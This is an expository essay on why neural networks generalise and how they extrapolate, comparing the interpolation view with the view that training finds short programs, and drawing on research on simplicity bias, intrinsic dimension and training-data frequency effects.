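Suppose the network has plenty of measurements of the tap between positions 0 and 4. The curve's slope at 4 is 8, so beyond that point the network's prediction rises by roughly 8 litres per position. It reaches about 384 litres at position 50, where the true rule gives 2,500.

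If the target is linear, the straight line can be correct at any distance from the training data. Xu and colleagues proved that in $d$ dimensions, $2d$ well-chosen examples can be enough for this, one in each direction along every axis. But when one input never varied in training, or some inputs were always positive, the networks extrapolated badly even on linear targets. This may explain an example by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that Freeborn discusses, in which a network learned to copy even numbers and then gave nonsensical results for odd ones. Although 7 lies between 6 and 8 on a number line, every even number ends in 0 in binary, so if the network read binary digits, the last digit never changed in its training data.

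How a network extrapolates depends on its units. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network whose units square their inputs extrapolated quadratic functions well, but a four-layer version did not, because stacking squares produces higher powers. The output of a network with S-shaped units (tanh or sigmoid) flattens exponentially fast, as Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) proved for functions of one variable in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*.

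*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found a different pattern for pictures and text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions drifted towards the best single answer a network could give without seeing the input. For a digit classifier trained on equal numbers of each digit, that answer is about 10% for every class. The drift appeared across eight datasets and three loss functions. The researchers measured how unfamiliar the inputs were by training a separate small model to tell training data from test data, so the measure did not depend on the network's own answers.

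They traced the drift to the later layers. A trained layer responds mainly to the few input directions that familiar examples use. An unfamiliar picture has less of its signal along those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. Eventually the result depends mostly on the fixed numbers that each layer adds regardless of the input, and these came close to the best constant answer. Exceptions included pictures that an attacker had altered to fool the network.

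A designer can use this tendency to make a network abstain when it reverts to a constant answer. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, minus 4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess gets an average reward of minus 3.5, which is worse than the 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts to the best constant answer abstains.

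The findings of straight lines and constants can both hold because the experiments moved away from the data in different ways. Xu and colleagues made the input steadily larger in one direction. Kang and colleagues rotated pictures, added noise or swapped photographs for sketches, which changes the kind of input more than its size. Neither behaviour amounts to computing the right function, though the drift to a constant is more acceptable if the constant is a cautious answer.

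Smooth functions can sometimes be extrapolated well. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, note that networks in scientific computing often generalise much further from their training data than pessimistic guarantees imply. They also describe a "blessing of high dimensionality", in which a function that is smoother in its later coordinates can be extrapolated stably over larger and larger ranges of them.

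### A sine wave in two sets of coordinates

In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026), Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues trained a network to compute $\sin x$ for $x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, then tested it between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. Its error was 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside. They then gave an identical network the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$ instead of $x$, and its error was 0.3% both inside and outside the range.

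The pair places every $x$ on a circle, where $x$ and $x + 2\pi$ land on the same spot. Every test input therefore falls on a part of the circle that training covered, so predictions that were extrapolation along the line become interpolation around the circle. The surface, here the circle, is specified beforehand, as a fair test of Chollet's claim requires.

The new coordinates also hand the network the answer, since $\sin x$ is the first number in the pair. More importantly, a person chose them. On the training range, a certain ninth-degree polynomial stays within about 1% of the sine wave, then shoots off. If the polynomial had been the true rule, the network with circular coordinates would have been wrong by 99.8% outside the range. With noisy measurements, Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on how well any method can choose between two such rules. For at least one of them, the chance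 of identifying it correctly is at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}}{2\sigma}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of measurements, $\sigma$ the size of the noise, $\varepsilon$ the typical gap between the rules inside the training range, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 measurements, noise of 0.1 and a gap of 0.01, that chance is at most 69%. The sine experiment had no noise, so the bound does not explain its result. Its data could in principle have separated the two rules, but the network given plain $x$ followed neither outside the training range.

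A good fit also doesn't show that the coordinates are right. In a related task with several repeating inputs, a 10% mistake in the frequency gave a slightly lower error on the training range than the exact frequency did, but about thirty times the error outside it. Networks that had to learn the frequency did not reliably find it. A better check was to hold back measurements from just beyond the training range. This picked the sine coordinates over polynomial ones every time, while ordinary cross-validation, which holds back measurements from within the range, did so 81.3% of the time.

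Good coordinates are not always enough either. Aguilar and colleagues trained models to predict the length of a planet's year from the size of its orbit and the mass of its star, using only close-in planets around other stars. Kepler's third law is linear in logarithms. On more distant planets, a linear model using logarithms had an error of 3.8%, while a neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 60.9%. Unlike in the circle example, the distant planets are still outside the training range after the change of coordinates, and the network did not extend the linear relationship to them.

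Pretrained models seem to have already learned some coordinates. TimesFM, a forecasting model trained on many time series, continued the plain sine wave with an error of only 8.9%. When the data came from the polynomial, it also continued them as a sine wave.

### Extrapolating what a network can represent exactly

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) proposes, as a general rule for these cases, that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data, no matter how closely the model fits the data.

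Their clearest comparison is between $|x|$ and $x^2$. The graph of $|x|$ is two straight lines meeting at zero, which ReLU units can represent exactly, since $|x|$ is the sum of one unit that passes positive values and another that passes negative values with the sign reversed. A network trained on a range that includes the corner learns it and continues it with essentially no error. The square has no straight pieces. If a network joins the correct values at points a distance $h$ apart by straight lines, the largest error between them is

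$$\frac{h^2}{8}\max|f''|$$

where $f''$ measures how sharply the curve bends. For $x^2$ it is 2, so joining positions 1 and 2 gives an error of 0.25 halfway, the difference between 2.5 and 2.25 litres for the tap. More pieces shrink the error without removing it, and past the last measurement nothing keeps it small.

The condition requires both that the network can represent the function and that the training data identify which function it is. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, but if it is trained on only three teeth, nothing in the data would lead it to produce the other forty-seven.

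The rule explains the results of Xu and colleagues well, and for simple networks one can use it to predict the outcome before running the experiment. But "only when" is too strong if read literally. Exactness matters for extrapolating arbitrarily far, but an approximation may be good enough a little beyond the training range. Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that an S-shaped unit can stay close to a target that levels off without having learned anything about the region outside that range. In their own test on $x^2$, a network with GELU units, a smooth relative of the ReLU, followed the curve fairly well up to twice the training range, but at $x = 200$ it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

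Rocha and colleagues extend their conclusion to Transformers because every block contains an ordinary feedforward network. This step is less secure, because the result depends on how the input to that network is represented. If the network receives 50 as a magnitude, it has to extrapolate the squaring function far beyond its training data. If it receives the digits 5 and 0 and multiplies them column by column, it needs only the products of single digits and a rule for carrying. Training can cover all of those, even if 50 itself is far outside the training range. The outcome then depends on whether gradient descent finds the column-by-column method.

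## The view that networks learn programs

Multiplying column by column is a short procedure that works for numbers of any length. Some researchers think that training often finds procedures like this, and that networks handle new inputs because the procedure they found resembles the one that produced the data. The fullest recent statement of this view is *Deep learning as program synthesis*, a 2026 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong. The essay describes the view as a hypothesis that many researchers at the leading AI companies already hold but have not written up in one place.

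### What the view claims

The essay uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces that each read only a few inputs, as a logic gate reads two bits. Without that limit, a single piece could read the whole input and be a lookup table. The claim is about what training adds, since every network is already a program in the trivial sense that a computer runs it. The essay compares an untrained network to a programmable chip, which is a generic grid of logic, and training to an engineer's work of configuring that chip into a particular circuit.

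Many programs fit any given set of examples, so the view must also explain why training would produce some rather than others. Its model is Solomonoff induction, Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction from the 1960s. The method considers every program that fits the observations and gives a program of $L$ bits a weight of about $2^{-L}$, so a program ten bits shorter counts about a thousand times as much. No computer can carry this out, and even approximations take exponential time. The hypothesis is that gradient descent gets similar results with far less computation, though the author admits that nobody knows how it could.

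One commenter, who had trained in a program-synthesis lab, thought this amounted to little more than calling programs fancy curves. The author replied that fitting a polynomial searches only a narrow class of functions. A deep network can express nearly any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, yet it generalises.

The direct evidence comes from looking inside networks. Chris Olah and colleagues traced the connections in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found that a unit responding to cars takes its input from units that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies in the expected positions. The network uses the same edge detectors to detect wheels, faces and buildings. In a much smaller network that adds numbers the way a clock adds hours, researchers found a complete procedure for the addition, based on trigonometry.

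*Deep learning as program synthesis* adds indirect evidence. A short program can describe the true labels of photographs but not random labels, which would explain why Zhang and colleagues' network did well on new pictures only when it was trained on the true labels. Separately trained networks also tend to develop similar internal representations, as if they had found the same solution. This similarity is weak evidence, since two good smooth fits to the same data would also resemble each other.

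Researchers have rarely found anything as clean as the clock procedure in large networks. The author replies that neuroscientists' methods also fail to explain an old video-game chip, which certainly runs programs. The defence is fair, but it means that failing to find a program inside a network is little evidence against the view, so a better test is how the network behaves on new inputs.

### Functions built from small parts

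Chollet's dense sampling becomes impossible when there are many dimensions, and the manifold hypothesis avoids the problem by supposing that the data have few. The program view relies on the structure of the target function instead. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, give an example with eight inputs:

$$f = r\big(q_1(p_1(x_1,x_2),\,p_2(x_3,x_4)),\;q_2(p_3(x_5,x_6),\,p_4(x_7,x_8))\big)$$

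Four functions each read a pair of inputs, two more combine their results, and a last one combines those. If every number is rounded to one of ten levels, a single table for $f$ needs a row for each combination of the eight inputs, or 100 million rows. Seven small tables, one for each function, need 100 rows each, or 700 in total. With 16 inputs, the single table needs 10¹⁶ rows and the small tables need 1,500 in total.

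Poggio and colleagues proved a version of this for networks. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the number of units needed is of order

$$N_{\text{shallow}} = \varepsilon^{-n/m} \qquad\text{and}\qquad N_{\text{deep}} = (n-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2/m}$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ measures smoothness, as the number of times one can differentiate the functions and still get something continuous. A shallow network has one hidden layer. The deep network has the same tree structure as the function. With $n=8$, $m=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constant factors, the formulas give the same 100 million and 700. (The shallow figure is the best possible guarantee for arbitrary functions of that smoothness. Some particular functions need fewer units.)

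To prove this, we approximate each small function in the tree to within $\varepsilon$. An error in an early result passes through the later functions, which may magnify it. If each function magnifies errors by a factor of at most $L$, the final error is at most $\varepsilon(1+L+L^2)$, which is $3\varepsilon$ for $L=1$ and $111\varepsilon$ for $L=10$. In both cases, the resources needed for the seven parts add up instead of multiplying.

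The theorem has to assume that each part is smooth, because limiting each part to a few inputs rules out almost nothing by itself. Dahmen (2022), in *Compositional Sparsity, Approximation Classes, and Parametric Transport Equations*, points to the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which shows that every continuous function of many variables can be built from addition and functions of one variable, though those one-variable functions can be extremely rough.

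Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, have roughly the right wiring, since each unit takes input from a small patch of the layer below. They usually apply the same detector at every position. Poggio and colleagues trained such networks on CIFAR-10 with and without this sharing, and both kinds clearly beat networks that lacked local patches. The researchers concluded that the patches matter more than the sharing. This supports the idea of small parts but is a slight problem for the program view, because reusing a part is what makes a program short.

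A function has *compositional sparsity* if it can be built from a manageable number of parts that each take few inputs. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, prove that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time has this property. They do this by turning the calculation into a circuit of logic gates. They conclude that a deep network of manageable size exists for any such function. This contradicts Chollet's claim that many tasks have no network of reasonable size, at least for tasks that an ordinary program can do quickly. However, each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so the theorem doesn't imply that a network that sorts five numbers will also sort ten. And because face recognition, parity and encryption all have compositional sparsity, it can't explain why networks learn some of them more easily than others.

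### A preference for simple functions

A lookup table and a short program can fit the training data equally well. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argue that training tends to find the simpler function because far more settings of the weights produce it.

Their argument borrows from coding theory. Suppose we set a network's weights at random many times, and one function turns up once in every thousand tries. At most a thousand functions can be that common. Anyone who knows the network's design could list all functions from commonest to rarest and pick this one out by its place in the list, which takes about ten bits. A common function therefore has a short description. In general,

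$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights produce the function $f$, $K(f)$ is an estimate of the length of its shortest description, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network's design but not on $f$. The bound allows simple functions to be rare. It also doesn't prove that any function is common, which takes an experiment.

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network that takes seven bits as input and outputs one. There are 128 possible inputs and about 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions, so if all functions were equally likely, no feasible sample would contain the same one twice. In samples of up to ten billion random parameter settings, some functions appeared repeatedly. All the common ones had lists of outputs that compressed well.

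They also estimated the total weight of the functions that fit real training data, and used it in a bound similar to Wilson's. For handwritten digits sorted into two groups, the bound put the error of a convolutional network below 13.4%, and the actual error was 2.3%. For CIFAR-10, the bound was 48.5%, barely better than guessing, and the actual error was 32.0%. Sterkenburg and colleagues had objected that such bounds assume large weights for the right functions. Estimating the total weight from the network and the data partly answers this objection, but the bound still assumes that the probability of training picking a function that fits the data exactly is roughly proportional to the function's weight.

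A correlation between simplicity and good generalisation could have some other cause, so Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the strength of the networks' preference for simple functions. In networks with S-shaped tanh units, larger random starting weights weaken this preference. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and choosing among them at random gave chance accuracy on the test half. Networks with the strong preference did much better than those with the weak one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was complex.

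A modest weakening of the preference for simple functions does so much harm because complex functions are so numerous. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. With the strong preference, each extra bit also halves the probability of any one function, so the two effects cancel and a random network is about equally likely to land at any level of complexity. With a weaker preference, the growing number of functions outweighs the drop in each one's probability, so a random network will probably compute a complex function. This happened in the weak-preference networks even though the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one.

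These experiments are good evidence that the preference causes generalisation, at least on small Boolean problems. Training may strengthen the preference. Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) report in *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* that networks restricted to two-valued weights become algorithmically simpler as they train.

### Training may miss the short program

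Gradient descent can fail to find a short program even when one exists. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali that no efficient method can learn every small circuit from examples if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as modern cryptography assumes. The essay's author accepts this in the comments, saying that the weights of a large network can encode such a function and an ideal learner with unlimited time would find it, but gradient descent would not. The author adds that parity is also hard for gradient descent, for a different reason.

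Erdal and Schwenker (2022), in *Learnability of the Boolean Innerproduct in Deep Neural Networks*, studied a function that pairs up bits and returns the parity of the number of pairs in which both bits are one. A three-layer network can compute it with only $2n+1$ units for input dimension $n$, whereas an exact two-layer network must be enormous when $n$ is large. Yet for inputs of up to 16 dimensions, the three-layer network was much harder to train than the two-layer one and needed repeated restarts to find the solution. Accuracy rose to as much as 99% when the researchers built some of the correct connections into the first layer.

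Showing a network the intermediate steps also helps it learn. A commenter on the essay recalled an experiment in which a network answered the parity of $k$ simple questions about images. Training stalled at about $k=4$ when the network saw only the final answers, but worked up to about $k=20$ when it also saw the answers to the separate questions. Danhofer and colleagues argue more generally that any efficiently computable function can be learned if there is separate training data for each of its small parts. They conjecture that chain of thought works for this reason, since each written step is a small part of the problem. If so, the people who wrote the training text helped find the program by writing out steps.

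This leaves a weaker version of the view, in which training finds a short program when it can build the program in stages that each reduce the error. The essay's author similarly speculates that simpler programs may be steps toward more complex ones.

### Does "simple" just mean "smooth"?

The evidence that networks prefer simple functions might equally be evidence that they prefer smooth ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also tracked two measures of how easily its output changes when the input changes. For images, Valle Pérez's and Mingard's groups both measured complexity by the density of boundaries between classes, which is closer to a measure of roughness than of program length. Networks also tend to fit slow variation before fast variation, which again suggests a preference for smoothness.

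A more serious problem for this view is that Mingard and colleagues find the same preference in kernel methods derived from networks. These methods predict from a fixed measure of similarity and don't learn procedures, so the preference alone can't show that networks do. Mingard and colleagues use the preference to explain why large networks generalise at all. They suspect that feature learning helps explain why networks beat other methods on large datasets.

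A commenter asked why one should speak of short programs rather than simple functions, since a lookup table and a trigonometric procedure that compute the same function give the same output for every input. The author answered that gradient descent changes the implementation, so two networks that compute the same function can develop differently with further training. That is true, but the Boolean experiments compared only tables of outputs, so they provide no evidence about differences in implementation. The author also has no precise account of when two settings of the weights count as the same program. One can change the weights gradually from one program to another, with no obvious point at which the first becomes the second.

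The same commenter noted that a network's design and the use of altered copies of the training pictures as extra training data both make a real difference to accuracy. A universal preference for short programs would not obviously predict this.

### Tasks on which the two views disagree

The views make the same prediction when a rule is both short and smooth, or neither. They differ when it is only one of these:

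| Task | Short program? | Smooth? | If networks interpolate | If networks learn short programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap flow at position 1.5, from measurements at 0 to 4 | Yes | Yes | Success | Success |
| Random labels on new pictures | No | No | Failure | Failure |
| Parity of 40 bits, from a million examples | Yes | No | Chance accuracy | Success, if training can find the rule |
| Height of hilly ground, from a dense survey | No | Yes | Success | No short rule to find |

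The test that most sharply separates interpolation from learning a program is parity, which is whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. There are about a trillion strings of 40 bits, so a million training examples cover only about one in a million of them. Changing any one bit reverses the answer, so nearby examples don't help unless one also knows how many bits differ. Sums longer than those in training and the logic formula with one altered clause are similar tests.

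Failure on parity would count against the claim that training favours short programs in general, though defenders of the claim could reply that gradient descent failed to find the program. If a network learned parity from final answers alone, the interpolation view would have a harder time explaining it, unless the network had learned a representation in which the task is easy. For example, a network that counted the ones would only need the right answer for each total from 0 to 40, and a million examples include nearly every total that random strings produce. Looking up the answer for a total could then be called interpolation, but the network would still need a procedure for counting the ones.

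## Does accuracy depend on dense training data?

Chollet's account requires training examples that densely cover the surface on which the data lie. The number of examples needed depends on how many dimensions the surface has and how smooth the target function is. Statisticians worked out this relationship decades ago.

### How much data smoothness alone requires

Suppose a learner predicts by averaging the answers of all training examples within distance $h$ of the new input. There are two sources of error. The true answers at distance $h$ differ somewhat from the one the learner wants, which adds a squared error of about $h^2$ if the function changes at a limited rate. The measured answers are also noisy, and averaging $k$ of them leaves a squared error of about $1/k$. In $d$ dimensions, about $nh^d$ of the $n$ examples fall within distance $h$. A larger $h$ reduces the noise but blurs the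 function, and the best compromise makes the two errors about equal. Setting $h^2 = 1/(nh^d)$ gives a squared error of about $n^{-2/(2+d)}$. For a function with $s$ derivatives, more elaborate local fits reduce the blurring to $h^{2s}$, and the squared error becomes

$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$$

In 1982 Charles Stone proved that no method can guarantee a faster rate for all functions of this smoothness, as Kohler (2025) recounts in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network*. With $s=1$ and $d=30$, the exponent is 1/16, so halving the error takes $2^{16}$, or about 65,000, times as much data. A learner with a million examples would need about 65 billion, and its neighbourhoods would be only 29% narrower. For smoother functions with $s=5$ and the same $d$, halving the error takes only 16 times as much data.

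### How many dimensions do pictures have?

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the number of dimensions from the distances between neighbouring pictures. A point's tenth-nearest neighbour is typically about three times as far away as its nearest on a two-dimensional sheet, but only about 8% farther in 30 dimensions. Their estimates varied with the number of neighbours they used, from 7 to 13 dimensions for the MNIST digits, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose pictures had 150,528 pixel values each.

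They also tested whether this number affects learning. They took a network that generates pictures from a list of random inputs and fixed all but 16, 32, 64 or 128 of those inputs, which limits the number of dimensions in which the pictures can vary. They then trained another network to tell generated basenjis from generated beagles. It needed more examples to reach a given accuracy when more inputs were free. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side made almost no difference. So a large number of pixels does not by itself prevent dense sampling.

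The estimates are probably too low, though. Pope and colleagues checked their method on generated pictures with about ten dimensions, where it works well. But when Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, applied the same kind of estimator to artificial pictures with exactly 100 dimensions, it returned between 34 and 40. Their alternative uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. Close to the surface of the data, the quickest way to remove noise is to move a picture straight back towards the surface, so the model never moves it in the directions that run along the surface. Counting those directions gave 98 and 100 on two sets of artificial pictures with 100 dimensions. For MNIST, it gave 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9.

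The table shows how many times more data a learner would need to halve its squared error at Stone's rate.

| Pictures and method | Dimensions | $s=1$ | $s=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, neighbour distances | 13 | 180 | 5 |
| ImageNet, neighbour distances | 43 | 5.9 million | 39 |
| Handwritten 9s, diffusion model | 152 | 1.5 × 10²³ | 75,000 |

Low dimension therefore helps a lot, but it isn't enough by itself to support the premise. If the higher estimate is right, 60,000 digits are far too few to cover the surface, yet networks classify more than 99% of new digits correctly. This is partly because Stone's rate is for the hardest functions of a given smoothness, and digit labels are easier, since they stay constant over wide regions. It is also partly because a label doesn't depend on everything that varies in a picture. Bonnasse-Gahot needed only eight numbers from a trained network's last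 hidden layer to preserve its accuracy, far fewer than it takes to redraw a 9.

One way to check this is to measure the dimension after each layer as a network processes its input. Many researchers have done so, and their estimates usually rise in the early layers and fall in the later ones. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that the rise cannot be real. Nearly all standard layers stretch distances by at most some fixed factor, so an input's close neighbours stay close after the layer, and the true dimension can only stay the same or fall. The estimates still rose in image networks and in language models such as Llama-3.1-8B, so they are poor evidence for or against Chollet's claim that networks flatten a surface.

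### Learning which differences matter

Suppose each input has 30 numbers, but the answer depends only on one weighted sum of them. A kernel method that measures similarity by ordinary distance gains little from this, because two inputs with the same sum can be far apart. A network can adjust its first layer until its units respond only to that sum. Every example with a similar sum then helps to predict the new case, and the problem has one dimension instead of 30. With $s=1$, halving the error takes 2.8 times the data instead of 65,000 times. Guo and colleagues saw this advantage of feature learning over a fixed kernel on a small scale when their network's measure of similarity changed during training.

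Statisticians had methods for such problems long before deep learning, but had to assume the structure in advance. *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression* (2022) emphasises that networks can adapt to low-dimensional structure that nobody has specified. *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a class of functions for which a network's squared error shrinks at a rate close to $n^{-1/2}$ however many dimensions there are, a guarantee that kernel methods lack on that class.

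The same holds for functions built from small parts, which defenders of the program view emphasise. Kohler cites a theorem by Johannes Schmidt-Hieber for functions composed of smooth parts that each take at most $K$ inputs. Up to a logarithmic factor, the best-fitting network of a suitable design has a squared error of about $n^{-2s/(2s+K)}$. The exponent doesn't depend on the total number of inputs. If every part combines two inputs and $s=1$, halving the squared error takes four times the data, whether the function has eight inputs or 30.

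This weakens the case for dense coverage considerably, because the data only have to cover the inputs of each part, not all their combinations. But the theorem applies only if we have found the best-fitting network. For networks trained by gradient descent, Kohler's own theorem guarantees only a rate close to Stone's, with all $d$ dimensions in the exponent. Kohler notes that training just the last layer, which leaves the features fixed, would achieve the same rate, so the theorem doesn't show any benefit from feature learning.

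### Smooth fits and hidden spikes

Chollet's picture also needs the finished network to vary smoothly between examples. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, show that this takes a large network. About $n$ adjustable parameters are enough to fit $n$ examples exactly, but a smooth exact fit takes about $nd$. If a network with $p$ parameters fits noisy labels more closely than the noise warrants, its steepest slope is at least roughly

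$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The proof starts from the fact that when the dimension $d$ is high, a function with limited slope takes nearly the same value at almost every point. If its slope is at most $L$, its chance of matching $n$ random labels of plus or minus one is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so $p$ has to reach about $nd/L^2$ before one of them is likely to fit the labels.

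Bubeck and Sellke compared this law with experiments on MNIST, in a discussion they call highly speculative. If the dimension is between 15 and 150, the law predicts that a smooth fit needs between one million and nine million parameters. Networks trained to resist small malicious changes to the digits started to succeed at about 200,000 parameters and were still improving at three million. For ImageNet, the law predicts at least ten billion parameters, but the largest networks people had trained this way had about a billion.

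The law applies only to the function's steepest slope, so a smaller network could still be smooth near most of its data. A smooth exact fit also doesn't guarantee good predictions. To show that about $nd$ parameters are sufficient, Bubeck and Sellke constructed a function with a smooth bump of the right height at each training example and zero elsewhere. This function interpolates smoothly in the statisticians' sense, but in high dimension a new input would almost certainly miss every bump, so the prediction would be zero.

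The program view has a related problem, since it has relied on proofs that networks can represent a function compactly. In *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2023) ask how many samples it takes to recover a function when all one knows is that small networks approximate it well. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$ everywhere, any method needs at least about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ samples. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $d=30$, that is 10³⁰, ignoring constant factors. So many are needed because a small network can represent a tall, narrow spike, which a learner can't detect unless a sample lands on it.

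But a narrow spike hardly affects the average error. For functions that networks approximate very efficiently, some method achieves an average error of about $1/\sqrt{m}$ from $m$ samples, in any number of dimensions, though nobody has shown that the method is fast enough to use. A learner can therefore do well on typical inputs without dense data, but a low average error doesn't guarantee accuracy on rare inputs.

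### Do models do better on what they have seen more often?

If models rely on nearby examples, they should do better on common material than on rare material, even when the same rule covers both. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested this with GPT-J-6B, an early language model whose training text is public. They asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, after showing it two solved examples. The model got 36% right overall. When they sorted the questions by how often the first number appeared in the training text, accuracy on the most frequent tenth was 78 percentage points higher than on the least frequent tenth. For addition, where the model got 88% right, the gap was 17 points.

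Frequency may not explain the whole gap, because common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. But even the rare numbers appeared millions of times. A model that had learned to multiply should have handled 23 about as well as 24, but GPT-J did more than 20 points worse on 23. The gap nearly vanished for converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero. GPT-J seems to have learned that rule, but in multiplication to have relied mainly on products it had seen.

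Later models were far more accurate, but this pattern didn't disappear entirely. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, gave GPT-4 messages in a simple cipher. It decoded 51% correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding rule doesn't depend on what the message means. The follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1, which OpenAI had trained to write a chain of thought before answering. Its accuracy on the ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

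The follow-up also compared common tasks with rare versions of them. Earlier models were good at forming an acronym from the first letters of a list of words and much worse at using the second letters. The o1 model scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, though it wrote much more before answering the rare version. The accuracy gap reappeared on harder versions of the tasks. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse alphabetical order.

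These results don't show that o1 lacked a procedure. A model that decodes each letter correctly 99% of the time gets a 60-letter message entirely right only 55% of the time. If it also favours likely words, it can fix many of its errors in ordinary English, but it will also "correct" unusual words that it had decoded properly. Either retrieval or an unreliable procedure combined with expectations about language would therefore produce the pattern that McCoy and colleagues found. The near-perfect scores on second-letter acronyms favour the procedure over retrieval.

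In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in the training data of 34 image models. Ten were versions of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions and can classify a picture by choosing the best-fitting caption. The others generated pictures from text. Performance on a concept rose by about the same amount each time its number of training examples grew tenfold. To check whether near-copies of the test pictures explained the trend, they took a set of 200 million training samples, removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets, and trained again. Performance changed drastically, but concept frequency still predicted which concepts the model did well on.

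So both close neighbours and some other aspect of exposure matter. This is less of a problem for the program view than Razeghi's multiplication results are, because a model can't work out the name of a bird species by any procedure and has to learn it from examples.

Two studies from 2025 tested whether the combinations of concepts in a picture have to be familiar as well. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma et al., 2025) tested CLIP models on pictures whose objects had all appeared in the training data, but never all together. The models matched captions to these pictures almost as well as to pictures with familiar combinations. Their accuracy depended on how often each object had appeared on its own.

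In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) generated 200,000 pictures that each paired an object with something else, and measured how often the two words occurred together in the training captions, relative to chance. CLIP's accuracy was 14 points lower for the most unusual 5% of pairs than for the most usual 5%. The gap was only slightly smaller for larger models. Fine-tuning CLIP on photographs with an extra object pasted in almost closed a similar gap for new pictures of that kind, but made little difference to its accuracy on the generated pictures.

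The two findings are compatible, since a model can handle new combinations and still do better on familiar ones. They rule out the strongest form of the premise. The captions that Qu and Xie studied contain 21,718 common words, which form 236 million pairs and 1.7 trillion triples. No collection of 400 million pictures can cover the triples densely, yet CLIP handles many that are absent from its training data.

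### Tracing answers back to documents

Frequency studies can't show which training examples a model used for a particular answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to identify them for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if a given document had counted slightly more in training. Like the path-kernel formula, this method attributes every answer to training examples, so the informative result is which documents rank as most influential.

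For each model they took 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of the line between two points, and ranked five million training documents by their influence on each answer. For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions and 7% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even when the numbers differed, whereas most factual questions depended on separate documents. Many of the most influential documents for the slope questions explained how to calculate a slope, in mathematical notation or code.

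This is good evidence against the idea that the models looked up stored answers to these questions. It fits the program view better, and it also fits Chollet's claim that models store many small procedures and retrieve the right one. The main weakness is that five million documents are a small sample of the training data, so more influential documents may be missing from it. Ruis and colleagues reply that the sample contained documents with answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and that those documents ranked low. The result also may not hold for tasks where models struggle, because the researchers chose tasks on which the models were at least 80% accurate.

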